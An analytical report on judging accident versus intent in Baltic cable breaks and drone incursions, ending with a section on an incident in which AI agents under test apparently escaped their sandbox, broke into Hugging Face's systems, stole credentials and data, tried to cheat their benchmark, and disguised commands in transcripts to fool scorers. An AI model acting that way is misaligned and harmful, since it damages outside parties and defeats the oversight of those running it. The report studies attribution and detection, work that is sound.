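Nobody proved who put the anchor in the water. The charge did not claim that the captain had ordered it or that the boatswain had helped. News reports differ on what the court found about the lowering. Demokraatti reports that someone lowered the anchor, whereas Perälä (2026) writes in *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta Suomenlahden kaapelirikoista* that it "dropped or was lowered". If Perälä's wording is closer to the judgment, the judges did not need to rule out a fall to convict.

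The court could convict the captain and the boatswain because it was judging their conduct after the anchor was down. It concluded that both must have known the anchor was down while the ship crossed nine cables and a gas pipeline. It held that the captain had accepted sailing on with the anchor down, and that the boatswain had taken an active part in this for about two hours after the authorities first made contact. He had also neglected his duty as boatswain to see that the anchor was up.

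The defence answered each point. The men said they had believed the anchor was secure, and that bad weather and ice on the deck had made the anchor controls hard to reach. Prosecutors argued that investigators had found no mechanical fault, and the men's lawyers replied that ice and mud had covered the gear. The ice explanation deserves to be taken seriously, because ice could perhaps stop a latch from closing and then melt, leaving an inspector with gear that works perfectly. The corroded pin on the *Eagle S*, by contrast, was still there to photograph.

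The captain also said he had ordered extra securing wires for the anchors before leaving St Petersburg. This helps him against a charge of carelessness. But if the crew fitted them, the anchor could have fallen by accident only if the wires failed too, which makes an accident less likely.

The judges found more than knowledge. In explaining why the offence was aggravated, they said that the act had aimed to do as much harm as possible to society, and that only chance had limited the damage. The finding about the aim is the hardest to support from the published facts. A captain who discovered that he was dragging an anchor and feared the blame would also deny having a problem and sail on. The judges heard at least six days of evidence, which news reports can only summarise, so they may have had better grounds for this finding than those reports show. An appeal court could also reject it more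 easily than the others without acquitting anyone.

RIA Novosti's *Осужденный в Финляндии российский капитан Fitburg подал апелляцию* (2026) reports that the men, who had remained in Finland under travel bans, and the shipping company have appealed. The captain's lawyer expects the appeal to take up to a year. Russia's embassy argues that the trial itself violates the law of the sea convention. The district court had ruled that it had jurisdiction because the crimes were intentional and their effects reached Finland. That ruling goes further than the one in the *Eagle S* case, where the judges rejected the prosecutors' argument that Article 97 never covers intentional crimes. In Demokraatti's *Professori Fitburg-laivan käräjöinnistä* (2026), Kimmo Nuotio, a professor of criminal law in Helsinki, calls the question of jurisdiction very difficult even for specialists in international law.

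### The Vezhen and the line between accident and neglect

One of the exhibits the manager of the *Eagle S* submitted to the Helsinki court was a Reuters report on the *Vezhen* case, published on 3 February 2025 under the headline "Sweden says ship broke Baltic Sea cable by accident". Swedish prosecutors had ruled out sabotage in that case in only about a week.

The comparison is fair up to a point, because the poor equipment and seamanship that the Swedes blamed are close to what Finnish prosecutors alleged on the *Eagle S*. Sweden treated its case as an accident and Finland treated its own as a serious crime, largely because the prosecutors were asking different questions. The Swedes were investigating sabotage, and bad equipment was evidence against it. Finnish law had an offence that could cover a crew who expected the damage without wanting it, so the same kind of evidence became part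 of the Finnish prosecutors' case.

The *Eagle S* prosecutors also had a false answer to a direct question about the anchors. The Swedish explanation of the *Vezhen* break mentioned no such answer. Without the false answer, the *Eagle S* case would look much more like that of the *Vezhen*, and the appeal judges would have had little reason to treat the voyage as anything other than an incident of navigation.

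### What the gear and the warning can each prove

The condition of the anchor gear is evidence about whether the anchor was released deliberately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one anchor drag in 21 is deliberate, and that inspectors would find the gear in working order in 90% of deliberate cases and 10% of accidental ones. Working gear then multiplies the odds of a deliberate release by nine, from 1 to 20 up to 9 to 20, a probability of about 31%. Worn gear divides the odds by nine, which lowers the probability to about 0.5%. On these numbers, a deliberate release is much more likely on the *Fitburg*, where the lock worked, than on the *Eagle S*. It is still less likely than not, so the working lock alone could not have justified a conviction.

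A crew's response to a coastguard's warning is evidence about what it knew, whatever brought the anchor down. Before the call, a crew that has wrongly blamed the engine and a crew that is hiding something may behave in the same way. A question about the anchor gives the innocent crew a reason to check. Suppose that 90% of crews who knew the anchor was down would deny it and sail on, but only 30% of crews who didn't know would do so. That response then triples the odds that the crew knew, raising a 50% probability to 75%. "Are your anchors up and secured?" is a much better test than asking whether all is well, because more innocent crews would carry on after a vague question. The call to the *Eagle S* was also followed by physical damage, as four more cables broke. On the *Fitburg*, both cables seem to have failed before the call, so the next two hours are mainly evidence of what the crew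 knew.

Neither kind of evidence can identify who, if anyone, gave the orders. The *Fitburg* trail led back towards Russia, as would that of any ship that lost its anchor soon after leaving St Petersburg, whether by accident or on purpose. The reported findings concern two crew members and include no link to a state. The *Eagle S* indictment alleged none either, and Russia has denied involvement in the Baltic incidents, according to DW. Shortly before the *Fitburg* trial, officials from several countries around the North and Baltic seas told The Record that their governments were increasingly confident the cable breaks were accidents that the Kremlin had not directed. The verdict is a reason to doubt that the *Fitburg* case was an accident. To find out whether the Kremlin directed it, investigators would need evidence from outside the ship, such as payments or instructions from shore.

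## Drones lost or astray: Iran 2011, the Black Sea 2023 and Poland 2025

Finnish judges could infer what the *Fitburg*'s crew knew from how they answered the radio. A drone has nobody aboard to call, and operators who lose contact with one often can't tell whether a part has broken, ice has formed or someone has interfered. Finding the cause then depends on who holds the wreck and the flight data. Iran got the wreck of an American drone in 2011, while the United States kept the flight data. The United States had video of the 2023 Black Sea incident and released it within two days. Polish investigators collected wreckage from 27 places after drones entered the country in 2025, but the public still has no official explanation of why they came.

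### What a drone does when the link breaks

Operators call it a lost link when the radio or satellite connection to an uncrewed vehicle breaks. Most large drones carry instructions for this, loaded before take-off. The drone may fly home, land at a chosen spot, carry on with its mission, or circle at a set point while trying to reconnect. Investigators need these instructions early because they show what the drone should have done after it lost the link.

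A drone must be able to determine its position to fly home. Most rely on satellite navigation (GPS and similar systems) and on inertial sensors, which track the drone's movements but become less accurate over time. Jamming drowns out a signal, and spoofing replaces a navigation signal with a false one. Either can send a drone off course without physical contact.

An ordinary fault can also send a drone into airspace it should not enter. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout helicopter drone lost its link to its operators on a test flight from Maryland. It did not turn back as it was programmed to, and flew into restricted airspace near Washington before they regained control. The Navy blamed a software problem.

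Panter and Falcone (2022), in *Feedback Loops and Fundamental Flaws in Autonomous Warships*, explain how an uncrewed ship could lose contact with shore without being attacked. Its computers monitor the power and cooling systems but also depend on them, so a small fault can disable the equipment that would have reported it. Rough seas can shake a network cable loose, with no sailor aboard to push it back in. A new encryption key can fail to load, disabling the secure link. To operators on shore, the loss of contact could easily look like jamming.

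Ice can add weight to an aircraft and can also block its speed sensors, as it did on Air France Flight 447. The operator may see strange airspeed readings and a loss of height before losing contact. Each cause of failure leaves its own signs, but the operator can't see many of them.

| Cause | Signs in the vehicle's own data | Signs elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Satellite reception collapses while radio noise rises | Aircraft or ships nearby lost satellite navigation at the same time |
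| Spoofing | The satellite position looks healthy but disagrees with the inertial sensors or altimeter | Radar shows the vehicle somewhere other than its reported position |
| Software fault | Error codes, a restart or an instruction the vehicle did not follow | The same software fails the same way in a test |
| Icing | Airspeed falls or jumps about, and the engine needs more power to hold height | Weather records show cloud and freezing temperatures on the route |

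Most of the signs in the middle column are recorded in the onboard log, and operators receive only part of that log over the link. The causes can also combine, since a drone that has lost its satellite position is more likely to wander into bad weather.

### Iran and the captured Sentinel

On 4 December 2011 Iranian media reported that Iran's forces had brought down an RQ-170 Sentinel, a secret American stealth drone. State television showed it a few days later, nearly intact, with its underside covered. NATO's command in Afghanistan said that operators had lost control of a drone over western Afghanistan the previous week. Fox News later said the aircraft had been over Iranian territory.

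Iran first claimed to have brought the drone down, and later to have taken control of it. An unnamed Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that specialists had exploited a known weakness in the drone's GPS navigation to make it land in Iran. Silicon UK's *Iranians Claim Hack Brought Down US Drone Spy Plane* places the specialists in a cyber warfare unit of the Revolutionary Guards. Many outlets repeated the story, but this added no evidence because it rested on one anonymous interview.

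American officials blamed a malfunction. One senior official called the takeover claim "ludicrous". According to Fox News, officials said that neither weaponry nor technology had brought the drone down. They released no flight data to support this.

The aircraft's good condition was the best public evidence for Iran's version. A drone that tumbles from cruising height usually breaks up, so this one probably came down under some control. But an autopilot that had lost its link might also have managed a fairly gentle descent. Investigators could have tested the engineer's claim that the underside was damaged because the landing site and the drone's home base differed in height by a few metres. The onboard log might have shown whether the drone had been trying to land at its base, but Iran had the log.

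WIRED interviewed Todd Humphreys, who studies satellite navigation at the University of Texas at Austin, for *Iran's Alleged Drone Hack* (2011). The article judged Iran's claim not implausible, though "way harder to do than the Iranian boast suggests". In June 2012 Humphreys' group tested part of the idea in New Mexico by transmitting false GPS signals to a small civilian helicopter drone from several hundred metres away. The autopilot calculated that the drone was climbing and made it descend, and a safety pilot took over before it hit the ground.

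The test showed that someone could mislead a drone in flight without breaking into its computer, but not that Iran could have done this to an RQ-170. The test drone used open civilian signals, while American military receivers can use encrypted ones that are much harder to imitate. A large military drone should also have better inertial sensors, which could reveal a false position. Nobody outside the programme knows which signals the RQ-170 was using when its operators lost it. Leading one to a soft landing is also much harder than making a small drone lose height.

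A malfunction was the more likely explanation, because drones of that period often failed on their own and Iran's account required several difficult steps to succeed in a row. But the evidence was never strong enough to settle the question. The United States had the data sent before the link broke and knew the drone's lost-link instructions, but publishing them would have exposed a secret aircraft and probably a secret mission. Iran could have published the drone's log, but that might have revealed its method or shown that it had none. In 2013 Iran broadcast video that it said came from the drone's memory. Even if it did, Iran could have recovered the video whatever had brought the aircraft down.

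### Over the Black Sea

On 14 March 2023 an American MQ-9 Reaper crashed in the Black Sea after an encounter with two Russian Su-27 fighters. The US said the jets dumped fuel on the drone and one then struck its propeller, forcing the operators to bring it down. Russia denied any contact. Its first account, quoted by Snopes, was that the drone "maneuvered sharply, lost altitude and hit the water", which in effect blamed the drone or its operators.

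On 16 March U.S. European Command (2023) released 42 seconds of onboard video with a written summary. A jet approaches from behind, releasing fuel, and the picture is interrupted as it passes over the drone. When the picture returns, the propeller is undamaged. On a second, closer pass the camera feed fails for about a minute, which the editors cut to a few seconds. When the feed resumes, one propeller blade is visibly damaged.

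The video does not show the moment of contact. The lost feed alone was weak evidence of a collision, because the first pass had also interrupted the picture without damaging anything. The propeller is strong evidence because it was whole before the second pass and damaged about a minute later, and an independent fault is very unlikely to have broken a blade in that minute. The footage came from the American side, which had edited it for length. The Washington Times (2023) said it seemed to "at least partially confirm" the American version, which is about right, although Russia never published anything that explained the damaged blade. The wreck lay in deep water, and according to AVweb's *U.S. MQ-9 Downed After Collision With Russian Su-27* the Americans were trying to recover it, but they didn't need it to show that a jet had hit the drone.

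American officials did not know whether the pilot meant to hit the drone, though they believed senior Russian officials had approved the harassment, according to the NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2023). Flying into a spinning propeller also endangers the jet, so a mistake is quite plausible. Dumping the fuel was clearly deliberate, and a senior American military official thought the aim was to dirty the cameras or damage other sensors. If so, someone meant to damage the drone but may not have meant to bring it down.

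### The drones that entered Poland

On the night of 9 to 10 September 2025, while Russia attacked Ukraine, Russian drones flew into Poland between about 23:30 and 06:30. Polish and allied forces shot at them before anyone could know why the drones had crossed the border. Almost all appear to have been Gerberas, cheap drones that Russia uses mainly as decoys to occupy Ukrainian air defences.

The count of drones that entered Poland in September 2025 kept rising as people found more wrecks. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, first put it at 19. Euromaidan Press' *Poland revises drone threat assessment* (2025) reported 23 that November. When prosecutors closed their inquiry in October 2026, they had more than 30 drones from 27 places, according to Rzeczpospolita's *30 dronów wleciało do Polski we wrześniu 2025 r. Kto kierował nalotem?* (2026). Searchers had found one of them in a mine near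 Konin, in central Poland, according to European Pravda's *Poland awaits findings on drones that entered country in September 2025* (2026).

Polish ministers soon said that Russia had sent the drones into Poland on purpose. Arms Control Association's *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland* quotes the foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, who thought the Kremlin wanted to test NATO's readiness. The head of the Belarusian general staff, Pavel Muraveiko, blamed jamming by Russia and Ukraine, and said his forces had shot down some stray drones before they reached Poland.

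The number of drones is good evidence against unrelated faults. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one drone in 400 normally strays into Poland and that Russia launches 400 in a night. The chance of 20 or more independent strays is then less than one in a billion billion. But jamming is a shared cause that can divert many drones together, so the number is much weaker evidence against Muraveiko's explanation. Meduza, an independent Russian news outlet, thinks Gerberas probably use basic satellite antennas that jamming and spoofing easily disrupt.

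The extra fuel tanks looked like stronger evidence of intent because drones sent deep into Poland would need the fuel, but extra fuel would also take a stray drone farther. *Russian Drone Crashes on Polish Territorial Defence Forces Military Base*, published by the Ukrainian outlet Militarnyi, shows a flexible tank in one of the wrecks and reports that the Russians had fitted such tanks to increase range. Polskie Radio notes that analysts in Ukraine and elsewhere had also documented Gerberas with improvised tanks. If Russia often fits them for long flights over Ukraine, finding them in Poland is weak evidence of the intended target.

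The lack of warheads is even weaker evidence. Polskie Radio's analyst observed that removing a payload extends a drone's range, but Gerberas usually fly without one anyway because they are meant to draw fire.

The drones' routes may be more informative. One drone came down near Mniszków, 300 km from the Belarusian border, and another reached Oleśno in the north, about 80 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad. One might expect a drone that had only lost its satellite position to recover it after leaving the jammed area, then turn back towards its target in Ukraine. Some flew on until they ran out of fuel, which favours a planned route unless the jamming reached far into Poland or the drones' receivers never recovered.

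Khomenko, in *What Were Russian "Gerbera" Drones Really Looking For in Poland?*, relays a stronger claim from the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, that the flight paths followed main roads and radar stations towards Warsaw and Lublin. The claim lacks the comparison needed to support it. Almost any path across Poland would pass over some roads, so an analyst would have to show that the drones kept closer to them than randomly drawn tracks would.

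Polish investigators found Polish SIM cards in some of the drones. These could let a drone send data over the Polish mobile network, which would make sense if someone expected it to fly there. But Rzeczpospolita reports that modems with Polish and Lithuanian cards had turned up in Russian equipment two months earlier, so the cards may have been a routine purchase or part of earlier preparations. Knowing how often Russian drones that crash deep inside Ukraine carry such cards would help show whether they were routine.

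The prosecutors analysed the flight paths and traced the launches to mobile platforms in Russia's Bryansk, Kursk and Belgorod regions and in occupied territory. Only a few of the drones had crossed Belarus, although Militarnyi had reported at the time that all of them had. Muraveiko's forces could therefore have observed only a small part of the incursion themselves.

Prosecutors closed the case because they could not identify who had ordered and directed the attack. Most of the files, the explanation of that decision and the official answer on motive are secret. Rzeczpospolita reports that investigators lean towards a deliberate test of Polish procedures, which would also have made NATO and Ukraine use up missiles. The best evidence of intent would be a route stored in a recovered drone. A waypoint in central Poland would be very hard to explain by jamming, whereas waypoints only in Ukraine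 would suggest that jamming sent the drone off course. If investigators have found such a route, they have not made it public.

On the published evidence, it is more likely than not that Russia sent the drones into Poland deliberately, mainly because of how many there were and how far they flew, but the matter is not settled. Russia may also have launched decoys close to the border knowing that jamming would push some of them across. This would resemble the charge against the *Eagle S* officers, who allegedly expected damage without wanting it. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, called the incursion reckless whatever Russia had intended.

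Investigators also had to revise their view of the threat and the damage. In November 2025 the Polish general Maciej Klisz said the drones had been more dangerous than first thought, and a Euromaidan Press headline reported that they carried explosives. According to the 2026 findings, most were unarmed, though prosecutors won't disclose what the drones that were shot down had carried. In the village of Wyryki, the worst damage to a house came from a missile that a Dutch F-35 pilot had fired at a drone. Prosecutors closed that case too, after deciding that the pilot had acted within his powers, and the public will not learn whether the pilot made a mistake or the missile malfunctioned.

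### Strays that investigators could and could not explain

Four armed drones came down in south-eastern Finland in the spring of 2026. Investigators found three in late March, in Kouvola, in Luumäki and on a frozen lake in Parikkala, and the fourth in Iitti in April. By September, Finnish police and border guards had concluded that all four came from Ukraine, which was attacking Russian targets, and that nobody had aimed them at Finland. Demokraatti's *Suomeen harhautuneissa drooneissa räjähteitä* (2026) reports that the investigators blamed strong satellite navigation jamming over the eastern Gulf of Finland and the weather. Only one drone exploded when it fell, so the wrecks were probably easier to identify.

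Kaleva's *Syyttäjä lopetti Suomeen keväällä pudonneiden droonien esitutkinnat* (2026) adds that ending the inquiries did not mean the drones had entered Finland lawfully. The police had been investigating negligence offences that endanger the public, and the border guard had been investigating a territorial violation, so the prosecutor's decision concerns criminal liability as well as cause.

The Finnish finding gives some support to the jamming explanation for Poland, because jamming can help push long-range drones into a neighbouring country. The precedent is limited because Finland had only four wrecks over several weeks, all within roughly 100 km of the Russian border, compared with more than 30 in Poland in one night. Ukraine also had no evident reason to attack Finland, while several governments could name a reason for Russia to probe Poland.

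A drone hit the chimney of Estonia's Auvere power plant at 3:43 on 25 March 2026 and exploded. Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone incident* (2026) reports that the drone was too badly destroyed for prosecutors to establish its origin, even after they consulted Ukrainian experts and commissioned an examination. They closed the case in October, finding no grounds to think it was a deliberate attack on Estonia.

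By December Estonia's defence minister nevertheless included Auvere in a list of Ukrainian drones. Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026) describes his reasoning. Thousands of drones had attacked Russian targets near Estonia since March, but only 39 had crossed the border, and most had left within minutes. Ukraine denied using Estonian airspace deliberately, and the surviving parts gave no evidence against that denial. This argument from base rates is sensible and makes a Ukrainian stray the likely explanation for Auvere. The Finnish conclusion, by contrast, rested on an examination of the particular drones.

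The minister still listed several possible reasons why the drones strayed, including route-setting errors, technical faults and Russian air defences, which can jam or hit a drone. Estonia's radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently, so officials don't know when a drone whose wreckage was found near Aakre in August crossed the border.

Investigators can often settle the easier questions quickly from wreckage, such as the type of drone. In September 2026 searchers found a drone on Poland's Baltic coast on a Monday, and by Wednesday prosecutors had provisionally identified it as a Russian Gerbera 2 with a working warhead, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Przenosił materiały wybuchowe. Ładunek rosyjskiego drona wysadzono na plaży* (2026). The warhead makes this drone more dangerous than most of those of 2025, but a stray drone could carry one as easily as a drone aimed at Poland.

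### Testing whether software can separate faults from attacks

Engineers would like the vehicle itself to tell malfunction, natural causes and sabotage apart while it still has power. They can't learn much from real losses, because the cause is often unknown, so they simulate faults and attacks whose cause they have chosen. Siil (2021) built a testbed for this, DESCRETE, in *Mission Assurance for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, a doctoral dissertation at Johns Hopkins University. DESCRETE simulates missions by an underwater vehicle that gives tours, and lets the experimenter introduce system-level faults and attacks.

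Siil's vehicle carries a resilience module separate from the software that steers it. The module checks the tour plan beforehand, monitors the tour, issues warnings, makes small corrections and, as a last resort, takes control permanently. A monitor like this can keep a vehicle safe without identifying the cause of a problem, since the right response to a wrong course may be the same whether a bad sensor or an intruder caused it. An investigator has to find the cause, which is harder to automate.

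Suppose, for illustration, that a program correctly labels 95% of attacks and mislabels 5% of faults as attacks, and that 20 of every 1,000 failures are attacks. It would flag 19 of the 20 attacks but also 49 of the 980 faults, so only 19 of its 68 alarms, or 28%, would be real. In a war zone where half of all failures are attacks, 95% of the same program's alarms would be real. A detection rate from a simulator therefore can't be read as the probability that a particular lost vehicle was attacked. A simulator also contains only the attacks its designers thought of.

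## An intruder no one could name: AI agents at Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026 the staff of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had a log of more than 17,000 actions by an intruder but could not tell who was responsible for it. The intruder was a group of AI agents that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing. They had escaped from a test environment that should have had no internet access, gained administrator-level control of parts of Hugging Face's systems, and copied credentials, private code and some private data. Neither company knew that OpenAI was responsible until 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended.

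### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company was right that AI agents had carried out the intrusion. It had expelled the intruder earlier that week, rebuilt the affected machines and informed the police.

Hugging Face did not know which model the agents ran on. It said someone might have got around a commercial model's safeguards, or might be running an openly downloadable model that had none. Both explanations implied an attacker who had chosen the company as a target. The main model was an unreleased one that its developer was running with some safeguards switched off for a test. As with the yacht in the Nord Stream case, the true explanation was not among those first considered.

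Staff first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an openly downloadable model, on their own machines and finished in hours what they thought would normally take days.

Much of Hugging Face's evidence came from outside its own network. The agents had taken over a server belonging to a customer of another company and used it as a base. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that server. If the agents had wiped it, Hugging Face would have had only the traces on its own machines. Hugging Face used the logs for a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which appeared on 27 July. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier quotes the account's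 summary, which gives a count of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

### How the two inquiries met

The table compares what Hugging Face knew with what OpenAI knew, according to the technical report it published in late August. ExploitGym, the test the agents were taking, measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities.

| Date (2026) | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
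|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | An alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents are passing notes on an internal server. They let it continue |
| 5 July | | Staff find that agents have taken over the server, and shut it down. Cyber tests resume on 7 July |
| 8 July | | Agents on a rebuilt server reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break in and spread. Staff detect and expel them that week | |
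| 16 July | Publishes its disclosure, with the model unknown | |
| 17 July | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data is affected |
| 19 July | | An alert reveals agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | Recognises credentials that OpenAI asks it to replace | Finds those credentials in the agents' files |
| 21 July | | Announces that its models were responsible |

The agents that set off the 19 July alert were attacking OpenAI's internal systems, and OpenAI says this activity played no part in the intrusion at Hugging Face. While cleaning up, OpenAI's staff examined an account at an outside storage service where the agents had been keeping files, and found Hugging Face credentials there. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its own investigators knew the intruder had taken them. It had also found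 the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

No single match would have been conclusive. The agents had collected many credentials that their owners had left exposed on the public internet, where a second intruder could have found them too. The password to the storage account had also leaked. An OpenAI server name in the evidence could have meant that the intruder had broken into OpenAI as well, and on 17 July OpenAI was itself asking whether it was a victim. The three matches together are hard to explain unless the same agents were behind both sets of traces. OpenAI also had much stronger evidence in the agents' transcripts, which recorded what each agent read, reasoned and did.

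The alert that started OpenAI's response came three days after Hugging Face had gone public. As Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that it was responsible by asking for help with credentials that Hugging Face had already revoked. Early accounts made the process sound smoother. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* summarises OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, in which OpenAI's team discovered the odd activity, Hugging Face's team stopped it on their side, and the two teams connected. A reader could easily take that as the order of events.

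OpenAI could probably have worked this out sooner. By 16 July its staff had twice found ExploitGym agents misusing an internal server, and Hugging Face had just described an autonomous intruder that seemed to be built on security-research software. But the staff who had seen the agents' notes weren't deciding how to respond, and OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incidents did not grasp the notes' significance in early July. It accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. It also says that the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning text would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, OpenAI improved that system after studying this incident, so the test benefits from hindsight.

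### Counting the agents and finding their motive

On the day the two companies made the connection, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called the breach one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. A week later, Hugging Face's longer account still referred to "the agent" in the singular. The count rose to roughly 700 only when outsiders read OpenAI's records. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes that one or two agents were previously thought to be involved.

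The figure comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the three work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Roughly 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face would probably have found it almost impossible to count these agents, because they shared credentials, tools and an outside base.

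Hugging Face did better on motive. It inferred that the agents wanted to cheat by stealing the solutions to their test, partly because the only customer content they had opened was five datasets apparently connected with such tests. The transcripts support the inference that the agents wanted to cheat, but not quite that they wanted to steal solutions. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers but wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check their method, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring worked. OpenAI's own report is closer to Hugging Face's inference that the agents were looking for solutions.

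The agents had a reason to cheat. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and at least some of those 198 seem to be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI calls the behaviour misaligned, which is the best label because no outsider directed the agents, but faulty tasks and weak containment also contributed.

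*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) also separates who acted from why, both in this case and in Anthropic's incidents of the same year. At Hugging Face, the evidence of who acted is much stronger, because records at two companies agree on it, while the account of why depends almost entirely on files that OpenAI holds.

OpenAI set the scope of the independent review and could remove any non-public information from the published text. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Some of the agents under review had tampered with their own transcripts, having learned to make one command look like another to fool the scoring program. About 7% of the transcripts the reviewers evaluated contained small passages disguised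 in this way. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that no attempt it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different runs or different copies of the logs. Either way, Hugging Face's records are a useful check, because an agent would not change them by rewriting its own transcript.

### If the victim had been a government

Schneier thinks the same incident "would be an international crisis" if it had involved a Chinese company's model. He doesn't explain why.

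Suppose AI agents from a rival state's laboratory had broken into a ministry's network. After a few days the ministry would know what Hugging Face knew on 16 July, that someone's agents had got in over a weekend, stolen keys to several internal systems and hidden their instructions on public websites. Spies would do all of that. Analysts would also know that a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding agent against roughly thirty targets in 2025. They would reasonably start by thinking espionage was likely, and little in the network traffic would make it seem less so.

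If the name of a server at the rival's laboratory turned up in the logs, the ministry would be right about whose agents they were but would probably mistake the name for proof of an attack. In Hugging Face's case, the same kind of clue helped to show that the intrusion was an accident.

The correct answer emerged in July because OpenAI noticed something, contacted Hugging Face and received a frank reply. Between rival states, a laboratory might notice and keep quiet because calling the victim would amount to a confession, and a ministry might refuse to tell a suspected attacker what it had found. Nobody would be sure whom to call unless the two governments already had a channel for such incidents.

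Even if the rival offered an explanation, it would be weak evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state whose agents had escaped from a test would say so 60% of the time, and that a state caught spying would tell the same story 40% of the time. The likelihood ratio is only 1.5. China's claim that a storm made the *Newnew Polar Bear* drop its anchor had the same weakness. Transcripts would help, but the laboratory would have had weeks to edit them.

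The ministry's best evidence would be its own record of what the agents had looked for. If they had ignored the diplomatic cables and searched every machine for files about a software test, espionage would be an unlikely explanation. The record could still be ambiguous, because agents need the same credentials as spies to move around a network. At Hugging Face they collected credentials for its private network, its cloud services and its staff messaging system. A ministry that found such credentials had been taken could not wait to establish the motive before responding.

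Schneier also asks why the United States has not charged OpenAI under its main computer-crime law, and compares the case to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988. The two cases are more alike in damage than in intent. Robert Morris deliberately released his program onto other people's computers, and an appeal court held that this was enough to convict him, even if he had not meant to cause harm. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted the agents to leave the test. A prosecutor would have to argue from what staff knew after 27 June, much as Finnish prosecutors argued from what the officers of the *Eagle S* must have known about their worn anchor gear.

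### Tracing an agent to an account

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, use the Hugging Face intrusion to illustrate a general problem. A harmed party can see what an agent does but not who runs it. The vendor, the company that hosts the model, logs the account behind every session but cannot tell which sessions did the harm. They propose to link an agent to an account by putting a mark, which they call a canary, in something the agent will read and then searching for it in the vendors' logs.

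1. The harmed party reports the agent to an authority that vendors have agreed to deal with, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team.
2. The authority places the mark. If the agent answers messages, the mark can go in a message. If not, the authority has to guess where the agent will go next and plant the mark there, for example as an unusual file name. It records when the agent read it.
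3. The authority sends the mark and a narrow time window to each participating vendor.
4. Each vendor searches the text that went into its model during that window and ranks the sessions that match.
5. The vendor can warn or suspend the account behind a match, or hand the result over for investigation or legal process. The authority sees nothing of unrelated sessions.

The simplest mark is a random code. In the tests, the vendor used an ordinary text search to recover every code that reached the model. Some codes never reached it, because agents often strip or summarise a web page first. An operator who wants to hide can also destroy the codes by running all incoming text through a program that rewords it.

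For operators like that, the marks are features of meaning, such as an angry caller or a particular style of page. Many innocent sessions share any one feature, so the authority draws several at random from a long list and keeps the draw secret. The vendor looks for sessions containing most of them. Chocron and colleagues tested this with sets of five marks. The operator in the last column knows the full list of possible marks and rewrites each one it finds.

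| Setting | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% | 83.1% | 19.2% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 3.6% | 92.9% | 71.4% |

Evading the marks makes an agent less useful. In conversations with nine marks instead of five, targeted rewriting still left 84.7% of marked sessions traceable. It also more than doubled the length of the messages and lost over a quarter of the names and numbers in them. A scammer's agent is not much use without details such as its victim's name or bank balance. An operator could also discard every input that looked marked, but in the tests this meant losing between 43% and 84% of ordinary inputs.

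At a false-match rate of 1.5%, a search of 10,000 active sessions would return about 150 unrelated sessions along with the responsible one, so any single match would have less than a 1% chance of being right. The figure of 10,000 is a modest guess for one vendor's window, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July experiments alone. A stricter rule, requiring six marks out of nine, would cut the false matches to about 20 but miss the responsible session one time in five. A second round with fresh marks would narrow the list, but by less than multiplying the two false-match rates suggests, because a long and varied session that matches one set by chance is more likely to match the next.

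The tests have other limits. The conversations were synthetic, the hacking agent ran on a small model, and the marked examples of web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. The method looks strong for producing a shortlist when the operator is careless, but much weaker as proof against a determined one.

### What the method would have changed in July

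Hugging Face already had suitable marks in the credentials the agents had stolen. Chocron and colleagues allow any long string that the agent read and that is unique within the time window, which would include a stolen production key. The agents had also pasted such keys onto their message board, so the keys would have appeared in many sessions. After replacing the keys, Hugging Face could have sent the old ones to every large vendor and asked who had seen them. OpenAI and Hugging Face made much the same comparison by chance on 20 July, and a system for making it might have saved several days.

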